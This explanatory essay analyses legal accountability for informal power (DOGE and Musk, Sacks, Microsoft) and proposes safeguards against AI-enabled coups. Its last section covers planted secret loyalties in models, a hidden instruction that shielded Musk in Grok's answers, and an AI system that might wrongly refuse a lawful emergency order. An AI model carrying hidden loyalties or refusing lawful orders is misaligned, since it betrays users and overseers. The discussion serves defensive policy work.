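Musk, whose company develops Grok, spent part of 2025 in the US government. Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office. Within weeks its staff had gained access to computer systems across the federal government, cancelled contracts and begun closing the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of America's foreign aid. The White House told a court that Musk was not in charge of DOGE, although most people assumed he was.

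### Who ran DOGE

*Declaration of Joshua Fisher* (2025), a sworn statement of 17 February 2025 by the director of the White House Office of Administration, sets out the official position. Fisher said that Musk was a senior adviser with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself", who could only advise Trump and pass on Trump's directives. He also said that Musk was neither DOGE's administrator nor one of its employees. Fortune (2025) noted that Musk still promoted DOGE's work in public.

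Fourteen states had sued Musk and DOGE four days earlier. Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out their allegations in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025). The states alleged that on 1 February Musk called USAID officials and pressed them to let his team into the building, and that he threatened to call federal marshals when staff tried to block access to secure areas. The next day he wrote on X that his team had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the woodchipper". Managers at the Labor Department allegedly told employees to do whatever the team asked and not to worry about security protocols.

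The states listed ten agencies whose systems DOGE had entered, including the Treasury, whose payment system handles Social Security benefits, tax refunds and federal wages. The access had a formal basis, because Trump had ordered agency heads to give DOGE access to all unclassified records and software. But his order cited no statute that would let DOGE stop payments or close an agency.

Musk said that he asked Trump several times whether he was sure about closing USAID, and that Trump said yes. This supports Fisher's statement, since the president made the decision. It also fits Aghion and Tirole's description of a busy superior who approves what a better-informed subordinate proposes. The smaller decisions are harder to reconcile with Fisher's statement. DOGE staff allegedly gave USAID's acting leaders a list of 58 people to suspend, and Trump is unlikely to have picked the names. When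 contract officers wrote to their own superiors for authorisation, DOGE staff allegedly replied.

### When an adviser becomes an officer

The Constitution's Appointments Clause limits who may exercise major federal power. A president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a "principal" officer, such as a cabinet secretary. Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers without a Senate vote. The clause does not cover ordinary employees. The states argued that Musk was acting as a principal officer whom the Senate had never confirmed.

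Four nonprofit groups made the same argument in a linked case. Judge Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on it in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* in March 2026, using the two-part test for who counts as an officer.

- **A continuing position established by law.** The post must be more than fleeting, must not depend on one individual, and must involve more than incidental duties. DOGE's temporary arm had an 18-month life, and Musk was a special government employee, limited to 130 days a year, so someone else would have to take over. The status that let him keep his companies therefore helped the people suing him.
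- **Significant authority under US law.** Judges consider how important the decisions are, how much discretion the person has, and whether anyone else has the final say. The nonprofits alleged that the head of DOGE ordered agencies to cancel grants and dismiss staff, that officials obeyed, and that Trump was largely a "rubber stamp".

The government replied that the clause covers only lawfully created offices and lawfully granted powers. The plaintiffs said Musk had no lawful authority, so on this view he could not be an officer. The wording of the test partly supports this argument. But Chutkan called it extraordinary, because a president could then avoid a Senate vote by creating an office illegally and giving its holder powers that Congress never granted. She relied on earlier appeals court guidance, though a higher court could still prefer the narrower reading.

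The government's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, relies on *Andrade v. Regnery*, a 1987 case in which an appeals court allowed unappointed staff to plan and carry out job cuts because a properly appointed official had the final say. Chutkan distinguished that case because DOGE had allegedly given agency officials orders, not proposals. A careful White House could exploit this distinction by having a cabinet secretary sign whatever an adviser sends. The secretary would then have the final say on paper, and plaintiffs would have to prove that he could not have refused.

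### Where the cases stand

The table lists the main rulings, based on court documents, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *New Mexico v. Musk*, and reports by Fortune (2025) and PBS. Former USAID employees and contractors brought the USAID case separately in Maryland.

| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | States | Chutkan refuses an emergency order because the states have not shown imminent harm to themselves |
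| 18 March 2025 | USAID | Judge Theodore Chuang finds that Musk probably violated the Appointments Clause, and limits what DOGE can do at USAID |
| 28 March 2025 | USAID | The Fourth Circuit appeals court suspends Chuang's order |
| 27 May 2025 | States | Chutkan lets the claims against Musk and DOGE proceed but removes Trump from the case |
| 4 March 2026 | USAID | The Fourth Circuit blocks Musk's deposition for now, by two votes to one |
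| 23 March 2026 | Nonprofits | Chutkan lets the Appointments Clause claim proceed |

When the Fourth Circuit suspended Chuang's order, Judge Marvin Quattlebaum wrote that the evidence so far showed Musk acting as an adviser, and that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional". The plaintiffs' lawyer, Norm Eisen, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Lifts DOGE Limits in Musk Fight at Aid Agency* that the judges had not disputed that dismantling USAID was probably unconstitutional. They thought that complaint should be brought against the administration rather than Musk.

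Chutkan's rulings conflict with the Fourth Circuit's less than they appear to. At this stage of a case, a judge must assume that the allegations are true. She decided that the clause can apply to someone with the powers the plaintiffs describe, but she did not decide whether Musk had those powers.

Proving it has been difficult. The USAID plaintiffs obtained more than 2,500 pages of documents and questioned four witnesses without finding out who had decided to close the agency's headquarters and website. Chuang found that the government had effectively admitted that officials gave those orders orally and kept no record, so he allowed the plaintiffs to question Musk under oath. In *In re Musk* (2026), the Fourth Circuit overruled him for the time being, because high-ranking officials should testify only as a last resort and the plaintiffs had not yet exhausted other sources.

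Judge Roger Gregory dissented. He thought Musk's title seemed to correspond to "an entirely informal role", and noted that Senate-confirmed officials below cabinet rank often have to testify. According to Law & Crime, Chuang had made the related point that the plaintiffs wanted to ask about Musk's work as head of DOGE or in an unofficial role at USAID, not about his advice to the president.

The government has therefore argued in one court that Musk had no power to decide anything, and in another that he ranked too high to be questioned. Both could be true, since a senior adviser can have high rank without formal powers. But if judges accept both arguments, an informal adviser will be harder to hold to account than a confirmed assistant secretary.

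The courts have also been slow. Chutkan's latest ruling came more than a year after the suits began, and by then Musk had left the government. She held that she could not review past firings or cancelled grants, which belong before other tribunals. A victory for the plaintiffs in her court could prevent similar orders in future but would not restore anyone's job.

The Privacy Act of 1974 has produced a clearer result. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had violated the Act by giving DOGE access to the records of tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants, according to *Federal government lawyers ‘barely defend’ giving Elon Musk’s DOGE illegal access to government data* (Rogelberg, 2026). She did not need to decide whether Musk was an officer, because the Act applies to the agency that holds the records. She had not yet decided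 on a remedy, but she rejected the argument that the case no longer mattered because DOGE had broken up. A month earlier, another New York judge had accepted a similar argument in a suit over Treasury data, according to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*.

### Shadow directors in the UK

British company law imposes duties on people who run a company without sitting on its board. The Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to following. Shadow directors owe the company a director's duties as far as those duties can apply. A court can also disqualify them from managing companies or order them to pay towards an insolvent company's debts.

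A shadow director's influence does not have to be secret, and advice can count as an instruction if the board habitually follows it. A lender that attaches conditions to a loan is usually not a shadow director, because the directors can turn the loan down. If the lender then tells them every week which bills to pay, and they comply, it may have become one.

This test covers informal power better than the Appointments Clause does, because nobody has to prove that an office exists. But it requires a habit of following someone's instructions, so one decisive intervention is not enough. English judges have also generally required that a majority of the board follow the instructions, so influence over one important director may not count. Professional advice, such as a lawyer's or accountant's, is exempt. Without that exemption few people would advise a company in trouble, but it could also protect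 a consultant whose recommendations the board never questions. The Act also exempts a minister's advice, so a government that pressured an AI company would not become its shadow director.

### Controlling shareholders in Delaware

In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a controlling shareholder must treat the company and its other investors fairly. A shareholder with most of the votes clearly counts as controlling. Judges have also looked at whether someone with fewer votes controls the company in practice.

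A lawsuit over Musk's pay at Tesla tested how far that idea extends. In 2018 Tesla's board gave him a pay package worth up to about $56 billion. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled that he had controlled the deal, although he owned only about 22% of the shares when it was made. She found that he had close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him, that he set much of the timetable, and that the board barely negotiated. She cancelled the package, and upheld that decision after shareholders approved the package again. In December 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court restored it because cancellation had left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and awarded one dollar in damages. The court did not decide whether he had controlled the deal.

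By then Delaware's legislature had narrowed the test. Under its March 2025 amendments, a controlling shareholder must meet one of three conditions:

1. Hold a majority of the votes.
2. Have the right to choose a majority of the board.
3. Hold at least a third of the votes, and also have managerial power that makes the holding as good as a majority.

A chief executive with 22% of the votes no longer counts as a controller, however completely he dominates his directors. Supporters of the change wanted predictability, because companies had complained that they could not tell whom a judge would treat as a controller, and some were leaving the state. But the new test gives less weight to the authority a person actually has.

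Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote, appear to meet the new test for a controlling shareholder, and the trust that elects most of the board may meet it too. But a controlling shareholder's duties protect the company and its investors, so someone who is harmed by an AI model and owns no shares cannot use them.

### Advisory committees and private calls

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the US president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all the members are regular federal officials. These groups need a charter and a fair balance of views, and must normally announce their meetings, hold them in public and keep minutes.

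PCAST, the science council that Sacks co-chairs, is such a committee. But the Act seldom applies to one person's advice, and courts look for an organised group with a fairly fixed membership and purpose. A president who phones ten executives separately has not formed a committee, even if they all give the same advice.

The exemption for officials can also help an informal adviser. In 1993 an appeals court treated Hillary Clinton, then first lady, as effectively a government official, so the Act did not cover the health-care task force she led. Her case and Musk's involve different laws, but they suggest that a person could be official enough to meet in private and still not need Senate confirmation.

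### How the tests apply to Sacks and Microsoft

None of these laws would have applied to Sacks when he called Trump on 21 May 2026, or to Microsoft when it helped bring Altman back in November 2023. The table applies each step, but uses the shadow-director test only for comparison, because neither the White House nor OpenAI's board is subject to UK company law.

| Test and step | Sacks | Microsoft |
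|---|---|---|
| Officer: is there a continuing office? | His council seat continues, but the call was not part of its work | Not applicable to a private company |
| Officer: does he have significant authority? | No. Trump had the final say | Not applicable |
| Shadow director: did they give instructions? | He gave advice, as far as anyone has reported | Partly. Its executives ruled out candidates for the board |
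| Shadow director: did the decision-makers habitually follow them? | No. Trump soon signed an order that Sacks reportedly "hated" | No. The directors had dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft |
| Shadow director: does the professional exception apply? | Probably not. He was not acting as a lawyer or similar adviser | No. It was protecting its own business |
| Controller: do they have a majority of votes or board seats? | Not applicable | No |
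| Controller: do they have a third of the votes and managerial power? | Not applicable | No. It had no vote on the nonprofit's directors |
| Advisory committee: is there an organised group? | No. He called alone | Not applicable |

Sacks falls outside the Appointments Clause mainly because he left the decision to someone else. The clause would have fit him better while he was AI czar, but even then Trump signed the orders that Sacks helped write. A law that treated everyone who calls and persuades presidents as an officer would also be unworkable, since presidents have to be able to hear from people who do not work for them.

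The case against Microsoft would have been a little stronger under Delaware's older approach. In a 2018 case involving the software company Basho, a judge held that an investor had taken control by using its contractual rights to cut off the company's other funding. Microsoft could have come close to that if it had threatened to withhold computing power until the directors gave in. There is no public evidence that it did, and offering jobs to the staff does not use a contractual right against the company. UK merger law's looser standard of "material influence" did fit Microsoft, but it was too late for the regulator to act.

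If these definitions were broad enough to cover Sacks or Microsoft, they would also cover much ordinary advice and commerce. It seems more promising to regulate the decision itself, by recording who intervened and limiting what any one person can order.

### Safeguards for AI systems and their use

Forethought recommends protections against AI-enabled coups and argues that even powerful leaders should want them, because nobody knows who will hold power next. The argument is weaker for a leader who is confident of winning. Several of the protections would also help against lesser abuses.

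**Rules on use** would require developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties. Governments would ban partisan uses, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. If AI had done the work of Hoover's agents, such rules might have stopped the FBI's surveillance of activists at the 1964 Democratic convention. They would have made little difference to DOGE, because people carried out the orders there. The main drawback is that a system may misread the law and refuse a lawful order in an emergency. No US statute requires these rules. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy ideologically neutral language models, but it doesn't address whose orders the models follow, and a president can revoke it.

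**Audits.** An audit for hidden loyalties might have found the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk in Grok's answers, but only if the auditors had also checked changes made between releases. Good audits take time and need deep access, and that access increases the risk that someone leaks the model weights. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outsiders helped assess their models, but it does not require an outside audit. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but does not specifically mention secret loyalties.

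**Shared access.** Forethought wants developers to give several independent groups access to their strongest systems. This would have mattered most in spring 2026, when the White House blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies. A law could have guaranteed access to bodies such as Congress's auditors and the courts' security staff, whatever the White House preferred. However, each additional user gives criminals or foreign spies another way to obtain a dangerous capability. That risk is probably worth taking for a short list of public bodies, but not for anyone who asks. No law in force requires either kind of access, and compliance with the June 2026 order is voluntary.

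A log of instructions would record who gave an important order or changed a model, and someone outside the chain of command would keep a copy. Logs would have made the most difference in the USAID case, where the plaintiffs could have learned who ordered the shutdown without questioning Musk. At xAI, an outside copy would have let investigators check the company's account of who altered Grok. But logs slow people down, and a future official could misuse a central store of officials' instructions as J. Edgar Hoover misused his secret files. Federal law already requires agencies to document their important decisions, but officials at USAID gave the orders orally anyway, so a duty to keep records needs a penalty for breaking it. California's law does not require developers to record each change to a system prompt.

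People who want to avoid a log can also use the telephone. An AI system could make this harder by refusing to carry out a major order until a named official had entered it in the log. That would work only for orders the AI itself carries out, and only if the official could not switch the requirement off.

The White House could publish a list of outsiders who spoke to the president or his staff about a pending executive order. Sacks could still have called Trump, but the officials who wrote the order and the companies that supported it would have known whom to answer. A 1993 executive order already requires the White House office that reviews regulations to disclose its meetings with outsiders about them, but this requirement doesn't cover executive orders. Lobbying law requires paid lobbyists to report their work, but not a private citizen who gives the president his own opinion.

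A president would object that advisers speak less frankly if the public knows they called, and a court might agree that Congress cannot force him to reveal such conversations. Publishing only the names, dates and subjects, after he has signed or dropped the order, would protect most of that frankness. Even a modest rule would be hard to enforce against an unwilling president. In February 2026, a year after DOGE's busiest weeks, the government was still fighting requests for its records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy*.

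**Whistleblower protection.** Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him over safety concerns. If that is true, his dispute with the company is the clearest case for this safeguard. California's law now protects employees of large developers who work on serious safety risks. Their employers cannot punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law took effect about three months after Kim lost his job, and it might not have covered him anyway, since it protects only some staff and some kinds of warning. Broader protection would produce some mistaken or malicious reports, and an employee could reveal trade secrets in a report. Those harms are modest compared with losing the few people who know that someone has tampered with a model.

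Whistleblower protections do not always help people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing. According to the states, the acting Treasury secretary refused DOGE's demand to halt payments and was then put on administrative leave. DOGE's staff got full access to the payment system soon afterwards. A rule requiring approval for that access from a second official, whom the same superiors could not suspend, would have done more than a complaint after the event.
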